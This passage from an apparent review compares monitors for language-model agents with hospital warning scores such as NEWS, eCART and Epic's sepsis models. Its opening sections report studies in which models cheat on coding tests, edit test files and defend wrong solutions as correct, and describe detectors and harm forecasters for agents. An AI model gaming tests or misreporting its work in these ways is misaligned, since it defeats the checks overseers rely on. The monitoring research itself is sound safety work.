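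At training step 40, the model defended 82% of the cheating solutions as correct and acknowledged 11% as wrong. By step 200, it defended 14% and acknowledged 74%, often while predicting that the tests would accept them. In effect, the model had learned to forecast separately whether a solution was correct and whether it would be rewarded. A value estimate trained on the reward would match the second forecast. An alarm could instead flag solutions with a high predicted chance of acceptance and a low predicted chance of being correct, though early in training it would have missed most of the cheating.

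The researchers could predict both judgments from the model's activations, with AUROCs of 0.86 for correctness and 0.90 for acceptance. But these figures measure how well the activations predicted the model's own replies, as scored by the judges, not whether the replies were true. The researchers also recorded the activations while the model was assessing finished solutions, so the results don't show that a probe would work while the model was writing code.

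The same measurements also gave early warning during training. The researchers tracked how often the model scored highly on all three questions about cheating solutions. This share passed 35% about 40 training steps before cheating became frequent. They chose the 35% threshold for description, however, and didn't test it in advance. Among versions of the model that cheated in under 5% of their attempts, those with a high score cheated 37% of the time 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those with a low score. Developers could use such a warning as a reason to inspect their tests, but an operator couldn't use it to identify which run is cheating.

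When the researchers corrected the reward by switching to complete tests, the cheating rate fell from 40% to 3%, but the score barely changed. After they brought the faulty tests back, frequent cheating returned within 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to appear the first time.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, measured expected reward directly by cutting a model's written reasoning short at several points, making the model answer immediately, and averaging the rewards for its answers. Models that reasoned honestly usually earned the reward only once their reasoning was nearly complete. Cheating models could earn it almost from the start, for instance because the correct answer was hidden in the problem's identification number. An alarm for low value would therefore not go off, but an unusually early rise in value is a clue that the model is cheating.

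The method flags an answer if the reward comes earlier than the model's average before training. In one test on mathematics, its F1 score was nearly 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a large language model that read the reasoning. In a similar test on programming, the scores were 0.6 and below 0.1. The method has to generate extra answers at every point where the reasoning is cut off, and the reward can also come early without cheating if the problem is easy. It also assumes that the model didn't cheat before training.

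Other detectors don't measure value. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) looked for directions in a model's activations that represent shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trained a classifier on activations from a cheating version of a model and an ordinary version. Such a classifier may learn to tell the two versions apart instead of recognizing the act of cheating.

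### Labeling the act instead of its success

The training labels for a cheating detector should mark every attempt to cheat, including those that fail. *HackTrace* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters on 173,561 coding runs by Qwen3-8B, using monitors trained with two kinds of label. One marked any run whose final files contained a shortcut, such as altered tests or hard-coded answers. The other marked a run only if the shortcut also worked, meaning the program passed the visible tests but failed a hidden set. An agent that deleted one test but still failed another would count as cheating only under the first label.

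On problems where the agent could edit the tests, monitors trained on successful cheating had within-task AUROCs of only 0.133 to 0.650 for detecting attempts. At the low end, honest runs usually received higher scores than cheating ones. Monitors trained on the act of cheating reached 0.962 to 0.998.

This accuracy is partly because the shortcuts were easy to detect. When the agent could edit the tests, it did so in 98.2% of the runs with shortcuts, so checking whether the test file had changed would catch nearly all of those runs. GPT-5.4 labeled most of the runs, and a human audit of 305 test runs, assisted by a language model, confirmed 97% of the labels.

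### Forecasting harm with a Markov chain

A monitor can also forecast harm, as safety critics do for robots. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) built such a forecast for language-model agents that use tools. They wrote 12 rules that assign each moment of a run to one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. The level depends on the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. For example, reading a sensitive file is mild, but then sending an email that can't be recalled is a violation.

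The forecast uses a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. The violated state is absorbing, which means that a run can't leave it. From the mild state, a run has a 13% chance of moving straight to a violation, a 74% chance of staying mild, and a 13% chance of becoming elevated. From the elevated state, the chance of a violation at the next step is 7%. The probability of a violation within two steps of the mild state is therefore

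0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 = 0.235

or about 23.5%. Within five steps it is 46.3%. The researchers also fitted a separate chain for each type of task. Starting from the mild state, the five-step risk was 85.1% for communication tasks but below 5% for system administration and debugging. The monitor raises an alarm when the risk exceeds a threshold for that type of task.

The model also predicts that every agent will commit a violation if it runs forever, but real runs lasted about eight steps on average. The prediction follows largely from the design, because the levels of data access and tool use can rise but never fall.

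The data came from 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks, with 72 runs held out for testing. The table compares the monitor with a keyword rule and a language model that judged each step. The last row, calculated from the violation counts for all 357 runs, shows what would happen if an operator flagged every communication and data-handling task at the start and ignored everything the agent did.

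| Monitor | Sensitivity | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Language model, judging one step | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Language model, also shown recent steps | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Markov chain | 94.7% | 11.8% |
| Flagging two types of task | 96.8% | 11.7% |

The Markov chain gave an average of 3.7 steps of warning, but flagging every communication and data-handling task does just as well. Violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of the other 157 runs. The result therefore provides almost no evidence that the monitor can tell a harmful run from a harmless run of the same task.

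The definition of harm is also crude. Fixed rules labeled about 85% of the steps based on tool names and file sensitivity, and Claude Haiku helped with the rest. The rules don't check what an email contains, so an agent that removed all personal details before sending a summary could still be labeled as leaking data. The language-model judges may have lost points for correctly treating such emails as harmless.

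### Forecasting harm over several horizons

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-written states with a learned world model. Before each action, a small network updates its summary of the run and predicts the state that would follow. It then estimates two scores, one for whether the proposed action would cause harm immediately and one for whether the run is heading towards harm within the next three steps. The training target for the second score is 1 at one step before the harmful action, 0.51 at two steps and 0.26 at three. Like a discounted risk, this score can't be read directly as a probability.

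The system blocks an action if the immediate score is too high. If a combination of the immediate score and recent longer-range scores is too high, the system holds the action and triggers a cautious response. Otherwise, it lets the action pass. The researchers set both thresholds by conformal prediction on harmless runs.

The system was trained on SafetyDrift's runs and labels, then applied with the same thresholds to three other collections. These mainly contain immediate dangers, such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page or document.

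| Test collection | Sensitivity | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard missed one of 27 harmful runs and gave a false alarm on one of 27 harmless ones. The best competing monitor had the same sensitivity but a false alarm rate of 33.3%. With so few runs, these rates are very uncertain. DreamGuard's warnings came an average of 3.6 steps before the harmful action. DreamGuard also reads the task instructions, so it could have learned which types of task usually end in a violation.

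DreamGuard performed worse on the other collections. On AgentDojo, a competing monitor had almost the same sensitivity (76.6%) with fewer false alarms (19.6%). On ASSE-Security, DreamGuard intervened before the harmful step in only 34.8% of harmful runs. An alarm at the harmful step can still prevent the damage, because the system checks each action before the agent carries it out, but it leaves no extra time for a person to investigate. If 1 run in 100 were harmful, only about 3% of alarms would be genuine at DreamGuard's AgentDojo error rates.

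For these three collections, GPT-5.1 proposed the first harmful step, and two people independently reviewed each proposal. The reviewers agreed on the exact step in 80% to 88% of cases and then settled their disagreements. These labels were made more carefully than the SafetyDrift labels the system had learned from.

In another test, on a live GPT-5.1 agent with simulated tools, 35 of 48 dangerous cases ended safely with DreamGuard, compared with 9 without a monitor and 32 with the best alternative. The agent completed 47 of 52 harmless tasks with DreamGuard and 49 without a monitor.

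A predictor trained on harm still needs information that distinguishes harmful runs from harmless ones. In *NEXUS*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) scored an agent's planned tool calls before it carried them out. Their monitor did well on several tests but reached an F1 score of only 0.591 on AgentHarm, where harmful and harmless requests often lead to the same tool calls and differ mainly in their purpose.

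## How accurate are hospital warning scores, and how many false alarms do they raise?

Hospital warning scores rank patients fairly well by their risk of getting worse, but most of their alarms are false. A 2024 study compared six scores on more than 360,000 hospital stays and found AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.90. At a strict threshold, only 14% to 23% of high scores were followed within a day by death or a transfer to intensive care. These figures are much more reliable than those for language-model agents, where tests of harm forecasts sometimes used only a few dozen harmful runs. Some newer hospital scores are also value functions, learned from patients' records by the same methods that train a robot's critic.

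### Scoring a patient by hand

The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) is a points system that a nurse can calculate by hand. Hospitals across England use its current version, NEWS2. The nurse gives each of six measurements 0 to 3 points, depending on how far it is from normal, and adds 2 points if the patient is on extra oxygen. A total of 5 means moderate risk, and a total of 7 means the patient needs an emergency response.

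Suppose a woman is recovering from a hip operation and breathing ordinary air. A nurse measures her vital signs in the morning and again in the afternoon.

| Measurement | 8 a.m. | Points | 4 p.m. | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 18 | 0 | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% | 0 | 94% | 1 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 118 | 0 | 105 | 1 |
| Heartbeats per minute | 94 | 1 | 114 | 2 |
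| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 37.6 °C | 0 | 38.4 °C | 1 |
| Total | | 1 | | 7 |

No afternoon measurement is extreme enough to earn 3 points, but their total reaches the emergency threshold. Experts chose the points from clinical experience, so finding the probability that a patient with a score of 7 will get worse requires counting how often such patients do.

NEWS also ignores the patient's history. A man with chronic lung disease who has had the same abnormal readings all week gets the same score as the woman whose readings changed in eight hours. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026), from a hospital in Wigan, England, describes repeated alarms for stable patients like him as a major burden on staff.

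### What learned scores add

A learned score gets its weights from the records of earlier patients whose outcomes are known. It estimates the risk under the hospital's usual care, much as a robot's critic estimates the risk under the robot's current policy. Because a computer calculates the score, it can use far more information than a nurse could add up at the bedside.

One such score, eCART, is a gradient-boosted model, which combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. It uses dozens of inputs that NEWS lacks, including trends. Two of its most heavily weighted inputs are the highest breathing rate and the lowest systolic blood pressure of the past 24 hours. Two other learned scores are the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index. The latter comes with record-keeping software from Epic, whose systems covered 48% of US acute-care hospital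 beds in 2022. Epic has never published its study developing the index.

Models that learn from data don't always perform better than NEWS2. The Wigan researchers first tried logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees on their own patients' data, and all three performed worse.

### Six scores on the same patients

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared these three learned scores with NEWS, NEWS2 and an older points system called MEWS, using 362,926 stays at seven hospitals in the northeastern United States. In 4.6% of the stays, the patient died on the ward or moved from the ward to intensive care. The researchers set each score's threshold to match the specificity of a NEWS score of 7, about 98.5%.

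| Score | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 42.5% | 23.3% | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 30.5% | 15.8% | 6 hours |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 31.5% | 19.1% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 27.9% | 16.6% | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 24.2% | 14.5% | 1 hour |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 27.6% | 16.9% | 5 hours |

Even at a specificity of 98.5%, most alarms are false because deterioration is rare at any given moment. The published rates imply that of every 10,000 NEWS readings, about 110 were followed by a deterioration within a day. A threshold of 7 flagged about 180 readings, including 34 of those 110 and 146 false alarms.

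The results look better when they are calculated per hospital stay, because a patient has many chances to trigger the alarm before getting worse. In 14.2% of stays, NEWS reached 7 or more before any deterioration, and these stays included 67.3% of those with a deterioration. About 22% of flagged patients got worse. eCART flagged 12.9% of stays, including 76.1% of those with a deterioration, and 27% of its flagged patients got worse.

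eCART's advantage over NEWS was clearest at a lower threshold. A NEWS score of 5 or more flagged almost a third of all stays and caught 84.2% of deteriorations. At a similar sensitivity, eCART flagged 41,540 fewer patients and missed only 66 more deteriorations.

Very short and very long lead times can both be misleading. Edelson and colleagues counted a missed deterioration as zero hours of warning. The Rothman Index caught only 47.5% of deteriorations at the strict threshold, so its median lead time was zero, however early its successful warnings came. At the lower threshold, a quarter of the deteriorations came at least 110 hours after the first NEWS alarm. An alarm more than four days ahead probably reflects a patient's frailty, which the staff are likely to know about already, rather than a coming crisis.

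Edelson and Churpek receive royalties from eCART, and Edelson owns part of a company connected with it. The comparison may also be biased against the Rothman and Epic scores, because staff could see them during the study. If a nurse responds to an alarm and prevents a deterioration, the alarm counts as false. But the results were similar whether or not hospitals sent these alarms to nurses' phones.

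NEWS had a higher AUROC than the Epic Deterioration Index at all seven hospitals. That is a poor result for a commercial product that draws on a patient's electronic record, but it may not hold elsewhere. Edelson and colleagues cite three earlier academic studies of the index, which appeared to do better than NEWS in two of them. One of those two counted calls to the hospital's emergency team as deteriorations, and staff may have made some of the calls because the index was high.

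The Wigan researchers eventually succeeded with a survival model, which estimates how a patient's risk changes over time as new measurements arrive. Its inputs include the NEWS2 score and that score's trend over 12 hours. At the model's highest alert level, 60% of alarms were correct, compared with 16% for NEWS2 scores of 7 or more. Part of this difference may come from a stricter threshold. The highest alert level requires a model score of 80, but on earlier patients a score of 20 had already performed about as well as a NEWS2 score of 7. The main test also included only 2,625 patients, of whom about 87 deteriorated.

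### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software to look for sepsis. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour.

Independent tests found Epic's sepsis model much weaker than Epic had reported. In 2021, Andrew Wong and others published a widely cited test of the model at the University of Michigan. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that the earlier research on admitted patients found a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%, which means the model missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases and about seven of every eight alarms were false. The Michigan study also found that the score often crossed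 the alarm threshold only after doctors had given antibiotics or ordered a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe illness.

Results from other hospitals were similar on average but varied a lot. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three studies with 922,754 patients or stays and found an AUROC of 0.65. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites.

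### Alarms that come after the doctor has acted

A score can look accurate because its inputs include signs that doctors have already recognized the problem, which researchers call label leakage. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders antibiotics. The order is one of the model's inputs, so the score rises at 2:20. At 3:00, the patient's test results meet the formal definition of sepsis. A standard evaluation counts this as a correct prediction made 40 minutes early, although the doctor learned nothing from it.

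*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this affected Epic's first model, using 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal definition. The researchers took each patient's highest score up to each of three cut-off times.

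| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors acted, Epic's model predicted sepsis no better than guessing. Leakage explains only part of the drop, because an earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less information about the patient. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. This smaller drop suggests that Epic's model relied on doctors' orders, but the simple model couldn't predict sepsis before treatment either.

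The training labels may come too late as well. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a standard definition that many models use as their training label. A model that perfectly predicted this label 4 hours ahead would flag the patient 3 hours after the average clinician in the survey would have started treatment.

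A single AUROC corrected for treatment can also be misleading, because how much a score depends on treatment varies with the definition of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) found that excluding scores after orders for blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics reduced the AUROC slightly under one definition and left it unchanged under two others. Under Sepsis-3, however, excluding scores after the first lactate order reduced it to 0.75.

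Tests of robot monitors can have the same flaw. An operator might notice a tilting glass and slow the robot, which then causes the monitor's forecast to drop. A test that includes those moments will overstate how useful the monitor is.

### The second sepsis model

In 2022, Epic released a revised, gradient-boosted model that each hospital system can adjust to its own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organizations still used the original.

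Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits in four health systems. It outperformed the original at all four, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. Excluding scores recorded after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures lowered the updated model's range slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90. Among the cases it caught, the median warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before doctors showed signs of recognizing sepsis.

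Doctors could see the alarms during this test, which may have inflated the results. The study counted a case as sepsis only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alarm that prompted those orders could help create the case it predicted. But sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the new model came into use, so the effect was probably small.

The threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases also differed between health systems: it was 14 in one and 37 in another. Even with these adjusted thresholds, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. In one system, the analysis had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases because these patients met the definition of sepsis within their first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the score that early without a blood count.

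### Counting patients or counting alarms

Most of these figures are based on the highest score in each hospital stay, but nurses and doctors respond to individual alarms. Wong and colleagues therefore also counted every score above the threshold. Staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 such alarms to find one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours, and 24 to 69 to find one that began within the next 4 hours.

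*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared counting by patient with counting by prediction on 31,951 hospital stays and emergency visits in the Boston area. The new Epic model ran without local adjustment, and doctors couldn't see its scores.

With one score per patient, the AUROC was 0.86, and there were six false alarms for every true one. For patients with sepsis, that score was the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began, so any earlier false alarms were ignored. For everyone else, it was the highest of the whole stay. They stayed for a median of only 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so they had less time to set off a false alarm.

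For the second method, the researchers took each patient's highest recent score at every hour after admission and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. The average AUROC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alarms for every true one.

Wong and colleagues had found higher AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual scores. Local adjustment may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay. Most sepsis began within 12 hours of admission, so when a study pools all hours, a model can raise its AUROC just by giving new arrivals higher scores. The within-task AUROC for language-model agents removes a similar advantage.

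To reduce interruptions, hospitals often silence an alarm for some hours after it goes off. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing for eight hours, the average AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, caused later correct alarms to be silenced. An operator who mutes a robot's alarm after a false one also risks missing a correct one.

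### A score trained as a value function

DETERIO is a deterioration score built with temporal-difference learning, which trains each forecast partly on the next one. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Model*, Shashikumar, Le and colleagues (2024) illustrate its purpose with low blood pressure, which may be harmless in a sleeping patient but an early sign of shock in another.

DETERIO's value estimate counts harm, so a higher number is worse. A patient gets 3 points for needing drugs to support blood pressure or the heart, 3 for severe lack of oxygen or needing a ventilator, 1 for a transfer to intensive care and 1 for dying in the hospital, for a maximum of 8. In the evaluation, 3 or more points counted as a deterioration. A small neural network estimates the value every hour from vital signs, laboratory tests, medications and existing illnesses.

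DETERIO first checks whether a patient's data resemble its training data, and gives no score if they don't. The inputs it rejected had more missing measurements than those it accepted, so an unfamiliar input may often be an incomplete record rather than an unusual illness. In those cases, it would be sensible to order the missing tests.

The researchers trained the score at two hospitals in San Diego and tested it on 13,750 later stays at the same hospitals.

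| Score | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETERIO | 0.775 | 45.5% | 92.0% | 20.5% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.721 | 30.0% | 92.9% | 16.1% |

DETERIO had an advantage because it was trained on patients from these hospitals and on the same definition of deterioration that the test used. The comparison didn't include a version of DETERIO trained directly on outcomes, so it doesn't show whether temporal-difference learning helped. Three of the researchers founded a company that sells this kind of software.

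The value doesn't seem to forecast points accurately. The alarm threshold for admitted patients was 3.5, so if the forecasts were accurate, flagged patients would have averaged at least 3.5 points. But only about a fifth of them deteriorated. Even if all of those had scored the full 8 points and everyone else had scored 2, the average would have been only 3.2. The value is useful for ranking patients but overstates how much harm to expect, unless many alarms counted as false only because they came too early.

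Shashikumar and colleagues also report false alarms per patient-hour, which makes it possible to estimate the burden on a ward. Thirty occupied beds produce 30 × 24 = 720 patient-hours a day. The paper gives two different rates for DETERIO in admitted patients:

- At 0.00358 false alarms per patient-hour, the ward would have 2.6 a day.
- At 0.00458, it would have 3.3 a day.

The Epic index, at a rate of 0.00399, would cause 2.9 false alarms a day on a ward. DETERIO causes slightly fewer or slightly more than that, depending on which of its two rates is correct. The higher rate is the same as the one given for the emergency department, so it may be a copying error, but the paper's results table doesn't include false alarms, so it can't be used to check. Either way, a ward would have about three false alarms a day, or one per eight-hour shift.

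That is far fewer than from alarms on single vital signs. *The Clinical Utility of Traditional and Machine Learning Alarms* (2026) studied 526 acutely ill patients who received hospital care at home with continuous monitoring. The company Biofourmis funded the work. For 30 such patients, the reported rates amount to the following numbers per day:

| Type of alarm | Alarms per day | Alarms that were clinically useful |
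|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits on heart rate and breathing, plus falls | 95 | 6.9 |
| NEWS | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Learned detector of unusual readings | 23 | 4.2 |

NEWS had the highest share of alarms that were useful, at 25%, but raised the fewest useful alarms overall. The learned detector, which was not trained on outcomes, responded to unusual heart rates, breathing and activity. It raised more than four times as many useful alarms as NEWS, but also about 16 more false ones a day. All three methods had low AUROCs, between 0.56 and 0.66, for a combined measure of safety events.

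### The lowest achievable risk of death

The scores described so far estimate what happens under usual care. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) instead estimates how low a patient's risk of death could be with the best possible treatment from now on. If even that lowest risk is 100%, the patient is in a medical dead-end.

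They used the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. At each four-hour step, the records show one of 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Two networks learned from the same records without discounting:

- The D-network gets a reward of −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise. A value of −0.3 means that even with the best later treatment, the risk of death is 30%.
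- The R-network gets a reward of 1 when a patient recovers and 0 otherwise. A value of 0.7 means that the best later treatment gives a 70% chance of recovery.

Every stay ends in one of these two ways, so perfect networks would always agree and the second would be unnecessary. With limited data, the second network helps check the first, though the check isn't independent because both were trained on the same patients.

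The networks also rate individual treatments. Fatemi and colleagues proved that a policy is safe in a certain sense if it never chooses a treatment more often than that treatment's best chance of a good outcome. For example, if a treatment leads to death or a dead-end at least 80% of the time, such a policy chooses it at most 20% of the time.

To judge a patient's overall state, the researchers took the median value across the 25 treatments, because the highest value was more likely to be an error. A red flag required a D-value of −0.25 or lower and an R-value of 0.75 or lower. For a yellow flag, the thresholds were −0.15 and 0.85. If the estimates are right, a red flag means that half of the possible treatments carry at least a 25% risk of death, even with the best care afterwards, but it doesn't mean that death is inevitable.

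The researchers tested the flags on 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived.

| Red flags | Patients who died | Patients who survived |
|---|---|---|
| Patient judged to be in a dead-end 48 hours before the end of the record | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Treatments flagged 24 hours before the end | Over 12% | 0.6% |
| Patient flagged for more than eight hours in a row | 32.6% | 0.5% |

The method raised few false alarms but also gave few early warnings. If the 48-hour percentages refer to all the test patients, it flagged about 8 of the 282 who died and 5 of the 2,660 who survived. Of the patients who later died, 89.3% had no flag of either color in their first eight hours of care.

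Yellow flags were more sensitive than red flags but much less specific. Fatemi and colleagues looked at patients whose first flag, red or yellow, came at least 24 hours into the record and at least 16 hours before its end. Of these, 74 died and 77 survived. The two groups' values were similar before the flag and diverged afterwards.

No record can show that a patient was in a dead-end, because nobody can go back and try the other treatments. The "death" label also includes cases in which the patient asked to stop treatment or staff disconnected life support, so some apparent dead-ends may reflect a decision to stop treatment. The researchers warn against using the flags to withhold care, because withholding care could make the forecast come true.

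### Why overestimated values cause misses

An overestimated D-value is too close to 0, and an overestimated R-value is too close to 1, so either error makes the patient look safer. A flag requires both values to be below their thresholds, so one overestimate is enough to prevent it. Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces false alarms and increases missed cases.

The main cause is the selection effect described earlier for robots. Each training target uses the highest estimate among the 25 treatments at the next step. Suppose the true D-value of all 25 is −0.30, and the network's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest estimate will average about −0.10, which is too high for even a yellow flag. The median is still about −0.30, so the patient gets a red flag at that step. But the network learns −0.10 as the target for the step four hours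 earlier, so the earlier warning disappears. The researchers reduced this error by choosing the best treatment with one network and evaluating it with another, but they still expected some overestimation.

Even perfect value estimates would tend to give late warnings, because they measure a patient's risk under the best treatment, which can still be low when doctors are about to choose a poor one.

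### Looking at the worst outcomes

In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) tried to correct this optimism in two ways. They added a penalty that keeps values low for treatments that rarely appear in the records, similar to the one Bharadhwaj and colleagues used to make a robot's critic more cautious. They also trained the networks to estimate the whole range of possible outcomes, and based the alarm on the average of the worst ones.

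Suppose a patient has an 8% risk of death, and the alarm considers the worst 10% of outcomes. Of 100 such patients, 8 die. The worst 10 outcomes are those 8 deaths and 2 survivals, which average −0.8. In general, for a risk p and a worst share α, the result is

worst-case value = −min(1, p/α)

If the estimates are exact, this only rescales the risk. A patient with an 8% risk still ranks above one with a 4% risk, and all patients with a risk of 10% or more get the same value of −1. Lowering the original method's threshold would have the same effect, so any improvement in ranking must come from more accurate estimates.

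The results fit this explanation. The researchers measured how well each version separated patients who died from those who survived, using 6,188 intensive-care patients with sepsis.

| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original method | 0.66 |
| With the penalty only | 0.77 |
| With the range of outcomes only | 0.77 |
| With both | 0.79 |

The penalty alone produced most of the improvement, without using worst-case outcomes. Learning the range of outcomes helped about as much, probably because it trains the network better.

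Killian and colleagues also report that the new method flagged patients about 10 hours earlier on average than the original. But the flags came earlier by a similar amount in patients who survived, so the false alarms came earlier too. A more sensitive threshold could produce the same effect. Showing that the method itself gives earlier warnings would require comparing lead times at the same false alarm rate, as Edelson and colleagues did by matching specificity.

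## What do clinicians do with the alarms, and do patients benefit?

Clinicians dismiss many alarms, often with good reason, because most are false. Still, some warning systems seem to have saved lives. In a randomized trial with more than 60,000 hospital stays, the risk of death was about a third lower when staff could see a score based on nurses' charting. Nonrandomized studies in California, Toronto and New Jersey also found fewer deaths, but many other systems made no measurable difference. When an alarm does prevent harm, the records show high-risk patients doing well, so a new version trained on those records can learn not to warn about similar patients.

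### Overrides and alarm fatigue

An override is a human decision to dismiss an alarm or not to follow its advice. Alarm fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from receiving too many alarms. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, staff with alarm fatigue override more alerts and judge each one by a quick rule of thumb instead of thinking it through. The 20 junior doctors interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described failing to notice alerts, using mental shortcuts to deal with them, and spending too much effort working out what they meant.

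Alarms from wearable monitors on hospital wards have had similar effects. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of these alarms and found mainly negative effects in 30 of them. In some cases, staff had deliberately switched the alarms off.

A high override rate can reflect frequent false alarms rather than staff who are tired of alarms, so the rate is informative only together with a count of how many dismissed alarms were genuine. Suppose 16 of every 100 alarms are genuine, which is about the rate for NEWS2 at its emergency threshold. A doctor with perfect judgment would dismiss the other 84. A doctor who dismisses 95 must have dismissed at least 11 genuine alarms, and even one who dismisses 84 may have dismissed some genuine ones.

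### How often clinicians override, and why

The best counts come from medication alerts, which appear when a doctor prescribes a drug that could harm the patient. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which the average share of alerts that doctors overrode ranged from 46% to 96%. Reviewers considered between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the type of alert.

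| Reason for the alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Weak kidneys | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Old age | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Doctors most often explained that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overridden alerts about drug interactions in primary care. In 61% of them, the prescriber promised to monitor the patient or adjust the dose, as the alert recommended. Prescribers who kept that promise came closer to following the advice than to rejecting it. Reviewers judged 158 of the overrides (32%) inappropriate, mostly because the drug combination put the patient at risk of a serious reaction.

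However, the recorded reasons are often uninformative. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.2 million overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Staff gave no reason for 38% of them and chose "physician approved override" for another 43%. Staff rarely typed an explanation, and 68% of the entries they did type were meaningless strings such as "Gjgfh".

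Fewer counts exist of how clinicians respond to deterioration and sepsis alarms, and they differ widely between systems. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that staff entered an evaluation for 89% of the 31,591 alerts from TREWS, a sepsis warning system developed at Johns Hopkins University. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. At clinicians' request, one hospital's version of TREWS waited for a sign of organ damage before raising an alarm, which means fewer false alarms but somewhat later warnings.

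Staff also distrust these scores for reasons other than the number of false alarms. Meehan, Core and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical Implementation of an AI Early Warning System Algorithm*, surveyed users of the Epic Deterioration Index after a pilot at the Mayo Clinic. Of 44 nurses, 59% said the score didn't help with care, compared with 19% of 47 doctors and other providers. Users complained that they couldn't see how the software calculated the score, that the score stayed high in patients with chronic illness, and that it was sometimes low in patients who were visibly getting worse. They also disliked the unpredictable delay between a rise in the score and a crisis. During the pilot, nurses had to notify a provider of every new high score, so false alarms gave them extra work, which may partly explain their lower opinion of the score.

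### Telling a justified override from a missed warning

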